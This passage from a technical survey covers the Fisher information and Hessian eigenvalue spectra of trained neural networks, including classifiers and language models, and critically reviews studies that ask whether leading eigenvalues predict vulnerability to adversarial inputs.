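No formula gives the eigenvalues of F once training has moved the weights far from their random starting values, so researchers measure them. Measuring them is harder than computing the spectrum of G(x), which reduces to a C × C matrix for each image. F averages over the whole dataset, and its dual has one row for each image-class pair. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the dual has 500,000 rows and takes up a terabyte. Storing F for a small language model with 168 million weights would take more than 100 petabytes.

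### Products instead of matrices

Practical methods compute only the matrix's product with a vector v, without forming the matrix. For F, the steps are the same as for G(x), except that v is a change to the weights. For the Hessian H, the product Hv is the rate at which the loss gradient changes along v. Automatic differentiation computes it with about as much computation as a few gradients require.

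When a model's weights fill many processors, two ordinary gradients are easier to get. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, move the weights a small step ε to either side along a unit vector v and subtract:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

A large step ε adds an error that grows as ε², while a small one magnifies rounding errors in proportion to 1/ε. By one estimate, the best step leaves an error of order 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. The choice of ε can change the measured spectrum. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, isolated outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² there was no clear separation, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

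With such products, power iteration finds λmax of F as it does for G(x). Each multiplication shrinks the unwanted part of the vector by the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. This ratio is 0.01 in the running example of a random network, with eigenvalues 1010 and 10, and 0.38 for the three-class softmax network, with outliers at 338 and 127. On a Hessian, power iteration can converge to a negative eigenvalue, because it finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value.

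### The whole spectrum from one random vector

The Lanczos algorithm extracts more information from the same matrix-vector products. It starts from a random vector and multiplies repeatedly by the matrix, but it keeps every intermediate vector and makes each new one perpendicular to those before it. After m steps, it produces an m × m matrix with nonzero entries only on and next to the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate those of the large one, the largest and smallest first.

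In the running example, F has one eigenvalue of 1010, 99 of 10 and about two million zeros. Since there are only three distinct values, three steps recover them exactly, apart from rounding. Each value comes with a weight, the share of the starting vector's squared length that lies along the matching eigenvectors. Multiplying the weight by the number of parameters estimates how many eigenvalues share that value. With a single random starting vector, the standard error of this count is about 14% for the group of 99 and about 140% for the lone outlier, so the outlier's count is nearly useless even though its value is accurate. Averaging over several starting vectors reduces these errors.

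Trained networks have many distinct eigenvalues, so each of the m values stands for a whole group. The method is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature when its results are averaged over random starting vectors. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) checked it in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, using a digit classifier with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. They replaced each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve to get a smooth density. With 90 steps and ten starting vectors, the estimated density differed from the exact one by 0.0012, where the total area under the curve is 1. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network with more than ten million weights, running the method with one starting vector on all of ImageNet took about half as long as training.

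Rounding errors limit the number of steps. As they build up, the vectors stop being perpendicular and the algorithm produces false copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, saw accuracy decline quickly from about 100 steps onwards, regardless of numerical precision. They therefore stored all the vectors and made each new one perpendicular to the rest twice. For 1,200 steps on their 168-million-weight model, this took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 graphics processors. As a rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest, here about one part in 1.4 million. They averaged over 10 million tokens of text and found the same spectrum with 100 million. *WinQ* (2026), which also estimates Hessian spectra of language models by this method, uses 200,000 tokens.

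Sometimes the trace of F is enough. If the entries of v are independent with mean zero and variance one, vᵀFv equals the trace on average. In the running example, where the trace is 2000, a single estimate with Gaussian entries has a standard deviation of 1435, because one eigenvalue makes up half of the trace. Averaging over a hundred vectors reduces the standard deviation to 7% of the trace.

Sun's method needs only one backward pass. It multiplies every log p_c of every image by √p_c and a random sign, sums the results, and takes the gradient g of the sum while holding the factors √p_c fixed. On average, ggᵀ equals F and the squared length of g equals the trace of F. The standard deviation of each diagonal entry of ggᵀ is at most √2 times the corresponding entry of F. An estimate from randomly drawn images and labels has no such guarantee, since a few extreme inputs can dominate it. But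 ggᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which averages 2000 in the example and so gives little information about λmax.

### One outlier per class

Early measurements used networks small enough for their eigenvalues to be calculated exactly. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) found a bulk of eigenvalues concentrated around zero and a few scattered far from it. The large ones depended on the data, while the bulk depended on the architecture. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) tested this on fully connected networks with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units and roughly 4,000 to 5,500 parameters. The data came from Gaussian clusters, one per class, with 2 to 50 classes.

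The reported number of large eigenvalues matches the number of classes exactly, but the detailed counts match less exactly. The table shows networks trained with gradient descent. One count uses the bend in the plot of sorted eigenvalues as the cutoff, and the other uses the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues.

| Classes | ReLU, count at the bend | ReLU, count at the largest gap | tanh, count at the largest gap |
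|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 | 21 | 4 | 3 |

The search for a bend in the spectrum gave no outlier count for the tanh networks. One outlier per class therefore describes these ReLU networks well but the tanh networks poorly.

Sagun and colleagues explain the rule through F, the first part of the Hessian. If images of one class have similar gradients, k classes supply only about k distinct directions, which account for most of the sum. Their explanation also implies that extra parameters should not add outliers. When they trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 MNIST digits, the number and size of the large eigenvalues stayed the same while the bulk grew. In a small convolutional network, training with batches of 512 images instead of 10 produced the same number of outliers, but they were larger.

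These networks had thousands of parameters. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for networks with tens of millions. Ghorbani and colleagues measured ResNets and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, several of them that large. The smallest, ResNet-32, has 460,000 parameters. More than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, so at most 46 in ResNet-32 were not.

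In networks without batch normalisation, the outliers were far from the bulk, and almost all of the gradient's squared length lay along the ten leading eigenvectors. Batch normalisation nearly eliminated both effects. When Ghorbani and colleagues computed the normalisation statistics from the whole dataset instead of from each small batch, the outliers came back and training slowed down, although λmax was about the same as with small batches. So λmax alone did not predict which network would train faster.

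The small eigenvalues are also not negligible in total. In a fully trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, those near zero made up almost half of the sum of all absolute eigenvalues. Couto and colleagues derive that, near an optimum, each eigenvalue λ contributes a term proportional to λe^(−2λt) to the loss at time t. The terms from large eigenvalues therefore decay early, and the small eigenvalues determine how long the rest of training takes.

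### Classes and pairs of classes

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traced the outliers to structure in the gradients ∇_θ log p(c′|x), whose outer products are averaged to form F. One can group these gradients by the true class of the image x and by the label c′. With ten classes, there are 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong label, such as cat images with the label "dog".

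The gradients cluster at three levels. Those of single images scatter around the average for their pair, the averages for the pairs scatter around an average for their true class, and the class averages lie away from zero. An average of squares always splits into the square of the mean plus the spread around it. Applying this twice splits the wrong-label part of F into three matrices:

- one built from the ten class averages, with at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, which gives the outliers;
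- one built from the spread of the pair averages within each class, with at most 80 nonzero eigenvalues;
- one built from the spread of individual images, which covers all the remaining directions.

In a confident network, the gradients for the correct label add little to the Fisher information. For a single image, the gradients for all labels, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. When the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, that label's gradient is therefore about one hundredth as long as the average wrong-label gradient.

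Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, re-examined published spectra and found that some have a second, smaller bulk between the main bulk and the outliers. The middle matrix can explain this second bulk, which the earlier papers plotted but did not discuss.

In random networks, the outliers come from gradients averaged over all images. In a trained network, the average gradients differ by true class, so the leading directions carry information about an image's class.

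### How the spectrum changes during training

At random initialization, large negative eigenvalues dominate the Hessian. In ResNet-32 they were gone after 400 steps, less than 1% of training, and the overall shape of the spectrum then stayed stable. The outliers also develop early. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), they are missing, or smaller and fewer, at the start of training and in networks trained to predict at random. This fits Papyan's account, since a network that has not learned the classes would not be expected to have distinct class averages.

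Later changes in the Hessian spectrum depend on the learning rate η. Meterez and colleagues describe how, in full-batch training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue typically climbs to the stability limit 2/η and then oscillates around it, a regime known as the edge of stability. Ghorbani and colleagues found that when the learning rate dropped at step 40,000 in ResNet-32 training, the large eigenvalues shrank substantially and stayed small, although one might expect sharper solutions because a smaller η raises the limit.

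Saturation is a likely explanation. A lower learning rate lets a network fit the CIFAR-10 labels more closely, which shrinks the eigenvalues of F through Q(p). Ghorbani and colleagues did not separate this effect from changes in the logit gradients. Computing the spectrum without Q(p) could separate the two.

### Language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. If the rule of one outlier per class carries over, there should be tens of thousands of outlier directions.

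Meterez and colleagues tested this in the most detail. They used the Adam optimiser to train a 12-layer transformer on 3 billion tokens of web text. They limited the vocabulary to 8,192 tokens so that the layers that read and write tokens would hold 10% of the weights, as in many larger models, instead of 40%. They then measured the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals F for cross-entropy, each with and without the rescaling that Adam applies to the weights.

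In models trained with 1 or 64 text sequences per batch, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue, which matches the vocabulary size. The head covers only 0.005% of the directions. Its eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer, the last weight matrix, which has one row per token.

We can work out from F why this layer would supply one outlier per token. Let h be the vector of activations that enters the unembedding layer. The block of F for the row of token c is the average of p_c(1 − p_c)hhᵀ. If the activations have a nonzero mean, as they do in most networks, each block has one large eigenvalue along that mean. The eigenvalue's size depends on how often the model gives the token an intermediate probability, so common tokens should produce larger outliers than rare ones, and the head of the spectrum should form a long slope rather than a clump. Meterez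 and colleagues see a slope, and connect the head to neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer activations to gather around one average per class late in training.

The split was absent from the model trained with 1,024 sequences per batch. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, which can fully even out the curvature of the unembedding layer with large batches but applies only the square root of the correction with small ones. This explanation applies to the rescaled matrices. Even the unscaled matrices are not exactly F, because they include a separate learning-rate multiplier for each kind of layer, and the choice of multipliers affects which layer dominates the head of the spectrum.

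Beyond the head, the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix fall as a power law instead of forming a flat bulk at zero. Between eigenvalue number 100,000 and number 10 million, λ_i is proportional to i^(−0.96). The exponent was the same for all batch sizes and with or without Adam's rescaling. A tenfold increase in i makes the eigenvalue about nine times smaller, so each tenfold range of eigenvalues adds slightly more to the trace than the range before it. The tail therefore contributes a large share of the sensitivity, although each direction in it contributes little. Its eigenvectors spread over all layers in proportion to the number of weights in each.

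The remaining loss is also spread across many directions. Meterez and colleagues estimated how much the loss could still fall along each eigenvector of the Gauss–Newton matrix (after Adam's rescaling). In the tail, this amount decreased only as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2), where i is the eigenvector's index. It is roughly half as large at direction 10 million as at direction 100,000, although the eigenvalue is about 80 times smaller. Most of the remaining learning is therefore outside the sharpest directions.

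Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, also found the power law in well-trained convolutional networks and language models. They report that the power-law structure predicts how well language models generalise, while sharpness measures, which often predict generalisation in convolutional networks, are nearly useless for language models.

Measurements on much larger models are coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) covers models with up to 70 billion weights, and Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion. They ran 10 Lanczos steps on text sequences of 64 tokens, without reorthogonalizing the vectors. This gives at most ten eigenvalue estimates and, by the rule of thumb, resolves eigenvalues down to a hundredth of the largest. They found very large negative eigenvalues, but the run cannot show whether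 there is one outlier per token.

Splitting the Hessian by layer could reduce the computation needed for large models, but it was inaccurate in a test on Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the model's Hessian by a random vector, once using the full matrix and once using only the diagonal blocks. The relative error was 0.94, and the cosine between the two results was 0.31. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025), however, cites reports of a nearly block-diagonal Hessian in GPT-2 and in OPT-125M, another small language model. The findings can be compatible, at least if both define blocks by layer. If each diagonal block were about twice as large as each off-diagonal block in its row, the 27 off-diagonal blocks together would still produce an error of about 0.94 and a cosine of about 0.34. The diagonal blocks would then be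 easy to see in a plot of the matrix, but they would not be enough to compute its spectrum.

### Hessian, F or observed labels

Most measured weight spectra are Hessian spectra.

| Measurement | Networks | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Sagun and colleagues | fully connected and convolutional, thousands of parameters | Hessian |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ResNet and VGG, 460,000 to over 10 million | Hessian, and observed-label matrix of batch gradients |
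| Papyan | deep classifiers | Hessian, split into F and the rest |
| Tang and colleagues | convolutional networks and language models | Hessian |
| Granziol and Juarev | language models, 160 million to 120 billion | Hessian |
| Meterez and colleagues | transformer, 168 million | Hessian and F, up to learning-rate multipliers |

The choice of matrix matters little for the leading directions. In ResNet-32, 99% of the squared length of the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors lay in the outlier directions of the observed-label matrix. Meterez and colleagues found that the unscaled Hessian and Gauss–Newton spectra always agreed at the largest eigenvalues.

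Papyan reports that the Hessian's outliers come from F, but that most of the bulk's energy comes from the other part of the Hessian, which contains the errors p_c − y_c. On ImageNet, where ResNet-18 does not fit every label, the negative eigenvalues at the end of training summed to 0.434 in absolute value and the positive ones to 0.449. F has no negative eigenvalues, so the Hessian there is far from F. In the language model, the tail of the Hessian falls with an exponent of 0.65 instead of 0.96, so it drops by a factor of 20 instead of 83 between the 100,000th and the 10 millionth eigenvalue.

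Computing F from observed labels can give the right eigenvectors but the wrong eigenvalues, which is the case Kunstner and colleagues warn about. If a two-class network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 on every training image, the observed-label eigenvalues are 99 times too small. If the network is equally confident on test images and wrong on 1% of them, the average observed-label eigenvalue matches that of F. An observed-label spectrum therefore depends on whether it is computed on training or test data, even if F is the same on both. A language model trained on most of its text only once does not fit its labels this closely, which should make the error smaller.

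### Comparison with the random-network theory

Karakida and colleagues predict C outliers, or C − 1 with softmax and many images. Trained ReLU classifiers and the small-batch language models come close to these counts, but for different reasons than in the theory, since the class averages that Papyan describes arise through learning. The theory also assumes that C is small compared with the width, which is not true of the language model, whose vocabulary of 8,192 exceeds its width of 1,024.

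The theory explains only some of the observed effects of batch normalisation. It predicts that normalising the hidden layers of a ReLU network over the whole dataset leaves the outliers in place, and Ghorbani and colleagues observed this with full-dataset statistics. With small batches the outliers disappear, which the calculation does not account for.

The MNIST networks of Sagun and colleagues did not show the predicted growth of λmax with width, but they were a weak test. All four had at most 70 hidden units and were trained with the same learning rate η, so the same stability limit, 2/η, applied at every width. The theory concerns networks near their starting weights, and testing it in trained ones would require wide networks at several widths, with the learning rate adjusted for each.

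At the start of training, theory and measurement seem to conflict, because F should have outliers at random weights but the Hessian has few or none. One cause is that softmax with ten equally likely classes reduces the outliers of F to a tenth of the size they have with a linear output. Another is that the errors p_c − y_c are still large, so the rest of the Hessian can hide the outliers of F. Only measuring F itself would settle the question.

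In theory, λmax should fall once a network trained with cross-entropy has fitted the labels. This agrees with the contraction in ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, but the fall should not occur in language-model pretraining. In the runs of Meterez and colleagues, the loss levels off near 2.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct next token, so the softmax stays far from saturation. Their spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training, and the curvature grew again as the learning rate decayed.

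## Do leading eigenvalues predict which inputs and models are vulnerable?

Several groups have computed λmax of G(x), or a related Fisher quantity, and compared it with the effect of perturbing the input, because weight spectra do not show how a network reacts to a changed input. Some rank the inputs of one network, and others rank networks. Ranking networks is harder because λmax depends on the scale of the logits, and that scale differs between networks.

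### Word substitutions in text

Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested λmax on text classifiers in *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so the researchers treated a text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the classifier, as the input x. They then changed words in the text to see whether the predicted class changed.

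In each attempt they replaced 10 to 20% of the words with words that have similar vectors in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. The flip rate is the share of attempts that changed the prediction. In a second experiment they moved the embedding along the leading eigenvector and searched for the shortest step that changed the class. The table gives the correlation of each result with the logarithm of λmax. The networks are a convolutional network (CNN), FastText, which averages word vectors, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word.

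| Dataset | Flip rate: CNN | FastText | LSTM | Shortest step: CNN | FastText | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| AG News, 4 classes | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Sogou News, 5 classes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

All 18 correlations have the expected sign and chance cannot explain them, but they are modest. A correlation of 0.38 means that λmax accounts for 14% of the variance in flip rates, and a correlation of 0.21 means it accounts for 4%. The stated sample sizes are 1,000 texts for the substitutions and 500 for the steps, although the p-values for Yelp are consistent with the two sizes being swapped.

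Datta and colleagues also compared the texts with the largest λmax to those with the smallest. Substitutions changed about 85% of the predictions for the Yelp reviews with the largest eigenvalues and 10% for those with the smallest. The rates were 50% and 5% for AG News, and 38% and 0% for Sogou News. The contrast is much sharper than the correlations because this comparison leaves out the texts in between.

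The classifier's confidence could explain much of the relationship between λmax and the flip rate. With two classes, λmax is p₁p₂‖∇s‖², where s is the difference between the logits. Datta and colleagues print two film reviews with eigenvalues of 5.25 and 0.0008. If ∇s had the same length for both, a probability of 0.5 for the first and 0.99996 for the second would produce the whole difference. They did not test whether the probabilities alone predict the flip rate as well as λmax does.

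Those two reviews also show that a small λmax is not always a good sign, because it goes with stable predictions, including some that should change. In the first, replacing "favorite" with "preferred" turned a positive prediction negative, which is plainly a fault. In the second, a negative review, replacing "worst" with "best", "poorly" with "brilliantly" and several other words with their opposites left the prediction negative, though most readers would have changed their minds.

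The statistics do not cover BERT, the only large pretrained model in the study. *Geometry matters* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, explains that BERT's eigenvalues took too much computation, so the model appears only in single examples. Changing one word altered the prediction for a review with λmax = 0.78, while four reversals did not alter the prediction for another with λmax = 0.55. The two eigenvalues are so close that they would hardly have shown in advance which prediction was more vulnerable.

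### A measure that reduces to confidence

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use the whole of G(x) instead of its largest eigenvalue. They choose a quantity of interest, such as the loss −log p_y for label y, and define its influence measure as

FI = gᵀ G(x)† g,

where g is the gradient of that quantity and G(x)† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. FI is the largest squared change in the loss that a small nudge v can cause, divided by vᵀG(x)v. Because of this division, rescaling the pixels does not affect the measure, whereas it does affect the length of the gradient. The same definition works for nudges to the weights.

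The invariance goes further than Shu and Zhu point out. A nudge changes the logits by some amounts u₁, …, u_C. The loss then changes by −(u_y − ū), where ū is the average of the u's under the model's probabilities, and vᵀG(x)v is their variance. FI is therefore the largest possible value of (u_y − ū)² divided by that variance. With thousands of pixels and ten classes, some nudge can almost always produce any combination of logit changes. The best one changes only logit y, which gives

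FI = (1 − p_y)² / (p_y(1 − p_y)) = (1 − p_y) / p_y.

FI does not depend on the network's gradients near x. It is 0.11 when the label has probability 0.9 and 9 when the label has probability 0.1.

This explains most of what Shu and Zhu found. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and looked at the five training images with the largest FI for each network and dataset. Most of these 20 images were hard even for people to recognise, as one would expect of images whose recorded label gets a low probability. The pattern of FI across images was nearly the same for small changes to the weights as to the pixels, since the formula is the same for both. On CIFAR-10 test images, the 90th percentile of FI was 0.343 for ResNet50 and 0.097 for DenseNet121, which the formula converts to probabilities of 0.74 and 0.91 for the predicted class. Shu and Zhu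 prefer DenseNet121 because it is less sensitive, but these figures show only that it is more confident. It is also more accurate on the test set, at 91.2% against 88.7%.

FI can still be useful for finding outliers. Shu and Zhu made 3,000 of them by laying one handwritten digit over another and randomly assigning one of the two labels. FI and the length of the loss gradient gave almost equally good trade-offs between hits and false alarms, but FI had higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the images it flagged were outliers.

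For a single pixel, FI does depend on the logit gradients, because one pixel cannot produce every combination of logit changes, but only their proportions matter. A pixel that affects every logit ten times as strongly as another has the same FI. Shu and Zhu changed the pixel with the largest FI in two test images, and the predictions changed significantly. They did not compare it with other pixels, such as the one with the steepest gradient.

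### Detecting images that someone has altered

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, compute the weight Fisher matrix for a single image. Their reasoning is that the trained weights suit ordinary images, so an image whose output would change a lot with the weights is suspicious. To save computation, they can merge all classes except the predicted one. The matrix then has a single nonzero eigenvalue,

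p(1 − p)‖∇_θ s‖²,

where p is the probability of the predicted class and s = log(p/(1 − p)). Two of their three scores, the trace and the sensitivity along the normalised gradient of log p, both equal this eigenvalue in the merged form. The third multiplies it by the squared length of that gradient.

They attacked images with ten gradient steps of limited size per pixel and measured how well each score separated altered images from originals. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random altered image scores higher than a random original, so guessing gives 0.5.

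| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | AUC of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.5% | 52.5% | 0.92–0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 0.77–0.79 |
| Fruits-360, 116 classes | 0.007 | 98.7% | 12.8% | 0.82–0.86 |

The scores work for detecting attacked images. An attack that stops soon after crossing a boundary leaves the image where the classifier is unsure, and p(1 − p) is large there. A large eigenvalue at that point does not show whether the original image had one, which we would need to know to predict its vulnerability. The attacker also did not try to keep the score low. Zhao and colleagues use eigenvalues for detection too, but take them from G(x).

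Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, compared a Fisher score with the entropy of the network's prediction, a measure of confidence. The score is the sensitivity of the output to a change in the weights along the direction that lowers this entropy, making the network more certain. They trained a network to sort photographs into six kinds of scene, then inverted the green channel of the test images, which cut accuracy from about 80% to 30%. The Fisher score detected the altered images with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the entropy and 0.76 for the average entropy of five separately trained networks. On credit-card transactions unlike those in the training data, the AUC was 0.70 for the Fisher score, 0.63 for the entropy and 0.70 for the averaged entropy.

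A Fisher quantity can contain information that the probabilities lack, at least about unusual inputs, but it fails when the network saturates. As Martin and Elster added more and more noise to a photograph of a street, the network settled on one class with a probability of almost 1, and all the scores fell towards zero.

### Robust and vulnerable classes

De and Säfken, in *The Myth of Robust Classes*, ask which classes are easiest to leave. From each CIFAR-10 image, they follow a path towards each of the other classes, using G(x) to choose the direction of each step but not computing eigenvalues. Along each path they add up the estimated change in L, the log of the ratio of the source class's probability to the target's. They analyse 3,659 paths that changed the prediction of one pretrained classifier.

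Paths from birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs tended to be shorter than paths from vehicles and horses. The average length was 42 for cats and 163 for airplanes, but the groups overlapped, since frogs averaged 112 and automobiles 98. Many paths ended in a class other than their target, which De and Säfken call shielding. They suggest that a class like "truck" may look robust only because the network assigns a large part of the input space to it, including images that look like nothing in particular.

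The idea is plausible, but the measurements are doubtful. If the steps were exact, the sum would equal the starting value of L, and a value of 163 would mean that the source class was 10⁷⁰ times as probable as the target. The printed algorithm also adds the step that raises L, which leads away from the target class. If the code does the same, that alone could produce shielding. De and Säfken acknowledge that they tested only one classifier and that random sampling makes each step inexact. They estimate G(x) from C/5 sampled labels, which is only two labels when there are ten classes.

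### Four architectures

Zhang and colleagues go furthest in treating λmax as a robustness score for whole networks. They adversarially trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, on CIFAR-10 using the C&W attack. For each network, they report the average λmax and the share of images on which C&W and PGD succeeded.

| Network | Mean λmax | Mean of 1/λmax | C&W success | PGD success |
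|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The network with the largest λmax is the easiest to fool with C&W, and the one with the smallest is the hardest to fool with either attack. Between these two, vulnerability does not consistently increase with λmax. ViT-B-16 has a smaller λmax than ResNet18, but both attacks succeed on it more often, and PGD succeeds on it more often than on any other network.

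Even the C&W order is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe samples of 500 images, but the C&W success rates exactly match 42 of 77 images, 17 of 74, 26 of 66 and 12 of 84, and the PGD rates fit the same totals. This suggests that they used about 100 images per network, and that each network classified between 66 and 84 of them correctly before the attack. If so, the success rates of adjacent networks in the C&W order differ by only 1.4 to 2.1 standard errors.

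Zhang and colleagues also derive a ranking from theory, from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18, ViT-B-16. They call it "largely consistent" with the measurements, but VGG16 is second least robust in theory and most robust in every column of the table. The ranking agrees with the C&W results on three of the six pairs of networks, the number expected by chance.

The ranking also doesn't follow from their formulas, which bound ‖J(x)‖ by products of the norms of the weight matrices. If every norm is 1, the bound is 1 for VGG16, 2,048 for ResNet18, about 160 million for ViT-B-16 and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet121. VGG16 also has the smallest bound if the norms all equal some other value. Ranking real networks would require their actual norms, and even then, bounds this loose would do little to constrain λmax.

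The step from ‖J(x)‖ to λmax also omits the factor of 2 mentioned earlier. The paper's appendix includes this factor, which is needed even for two equally likely classes.

### The mean of reciprocals

Zhang and colleagues note that the mean of 1/λmax puts the four networks in exactly the C&W order. But a few images can determine this mean. A single image with λmax = 2 × 10⁻⁸ among 500 would be enough to produce VGG16's mean of 97,685.6. If that image's logit gradient had length 2, as in the earlier two-class example, λmax would be this small when the predicted class's logit exceeded the other by about 19. In another comparison in the paper, which does not mention adversarial training, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 has a mean of 1.04, the lowest of the four architectures.

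Still, the agreement with C&W is not a fluke of four networks. Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet18 on six datasets.

| Dataset | Mean λmax | Mean of 1/λmax | C&W success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.44 | 95.24% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 5.69 | 62.07% | 94.83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.51 | 7.25 | 38.64% | 88.64% |
| Chest X-rays | 5.95 | 36.28 | 37.08% | 98.88% |
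| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 186.46 | 29.60% | 86.67% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 24,510.91 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The mean of reciprocals again gives the C&W order without an error, while the mean of λmax is badly wrong about the X-rays. (There is an exception on CIFAR-100, where ViT-B-16 has a higher mean of reciprocals than ResNet18 but a slightly higher C&W success rate.)

The likely reason is the way Zhang and colleagues ran the attack. C&W minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the lead s of the correct class. The original attack searches for a suitable c for each image, but they fixed it at 1 and allowed 20 steps. In a linear two-class model, the attack can then reach the boundary only if ‖∇s‖² is at least 2s. Otherwise the penalty on length outweighs the gain and the attack stops short, however close the boundary is. In the earlier example, with s = 2, a gradient of length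 2 and a margin of 1, the attack just succeeds. It fails if the logits are divided by 5 and succeeds easily if they are multiplied by 5, although the margin stays at 1.

The attack tends to fail on images with a large lead and a small gradient. λmax is also tiny on these images, so they dominate the mean of reciprocals. The two columns may therefore agree because both depend on the same gradients, not because either one measures the distance to the boundary.

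Masked gradients may also explain part of VGG16's good result. With ordinary training, PGD fooled VGG16 on 77% of CIFAR-10 images and the other three networks on 99 to 100%. An undefended network rarely keeps much accuracy under PGD at this strength, and the ResNet50 that Xuan and colleagues trained at temperature 1 fell to 0%.

Two other comparisons in the paper seem more favourable to λmax. Adversarial training with C&W cut the mean λmax of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and the C&W success rate by 68%. But the PGD success rate fell by only 13%, so the drop in λmax matched the drop in success much better for the attack used in training than for PGD. Zhang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 across single images between 1/λmax and the length of the logit gradient. A positive correlation would make more sense for λmax than for its reciprocal, and neither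 quantity measures whether an attack succeeds.

### Designing a decisive test

Across the four CIFAR-10 networks, mean λmax has a correlation of 0.88 with C&W success and 0.63 with PGD success. Neither figure is strong evidence of a relationship, because with only four data points, the correlation between two unrelated quantities exceeds 0.95 in absolute value one time in twenty. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 networks.

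Datta and colleagues compare inputs within one network, which provides plenty of data and keeps the scale of the logits fixed. A correlation found this way can show that λmax helps identify that network's fragile inputs, but not that a network with a smaller average λmax is more robust than another.

Both kinds of comparison need a control for confidence. The simplest control is to check whether λmax predicts vulnerability better than the probabilities alone, as Martin and Elster did with the entropy, and better than |s|/‖∇s‖, the linear estimate of the margin. When comparing networks, one should also adjust their temperatures first, as described earlier.

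Differences in accuracy also distort the success rates. The rates are calculated only on images that the network initially classifies correctly, which excludes the hardest 34% of images for a network with 66% accuracy but only the hardest 16% for one with 84% accuracy. Using only images that all the networks classify correctly would avoid this.

The outcome to predict should be the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation that changes each image's class, because λmax refers to Euclidean length. On images of 224 × 224 pixels, the size Zhang and colleagues used, the PGD limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a Euclidean length of up to about 12, which is far from small. The attacks have to be strong, with c tuned for each image, and at least one should work without gradients, as in AutoAttack.

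Zhang and colleagues leave RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under strong attacks, to future work because computing G(x) for hundreds of large models would take too much compute. Thirty CIFAR-10 networks would be enough for a first test. With 500 images and ten classes, the test would take 150,000 backward passes, the same number as three epochs of training on CIFAR-10.

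## Perturbing inputs along the leading eigenvectors

Correlations between λmax and vulnerability do not show whether moving an image along the leading eigenvector of G(x) changes the prediction sooner than moving it in other directions. Zhao and colleagues tested this directly on three image datasets, using a method they called the one-step spectral attack (OSSA).

### One step along the eigenvector

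The attack relies on the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence and looks for the perturbation η that solves this problem:

maximise ηᵀG(x)η subject to ‖η‖² = ε and loss(x + η) > loss(x).

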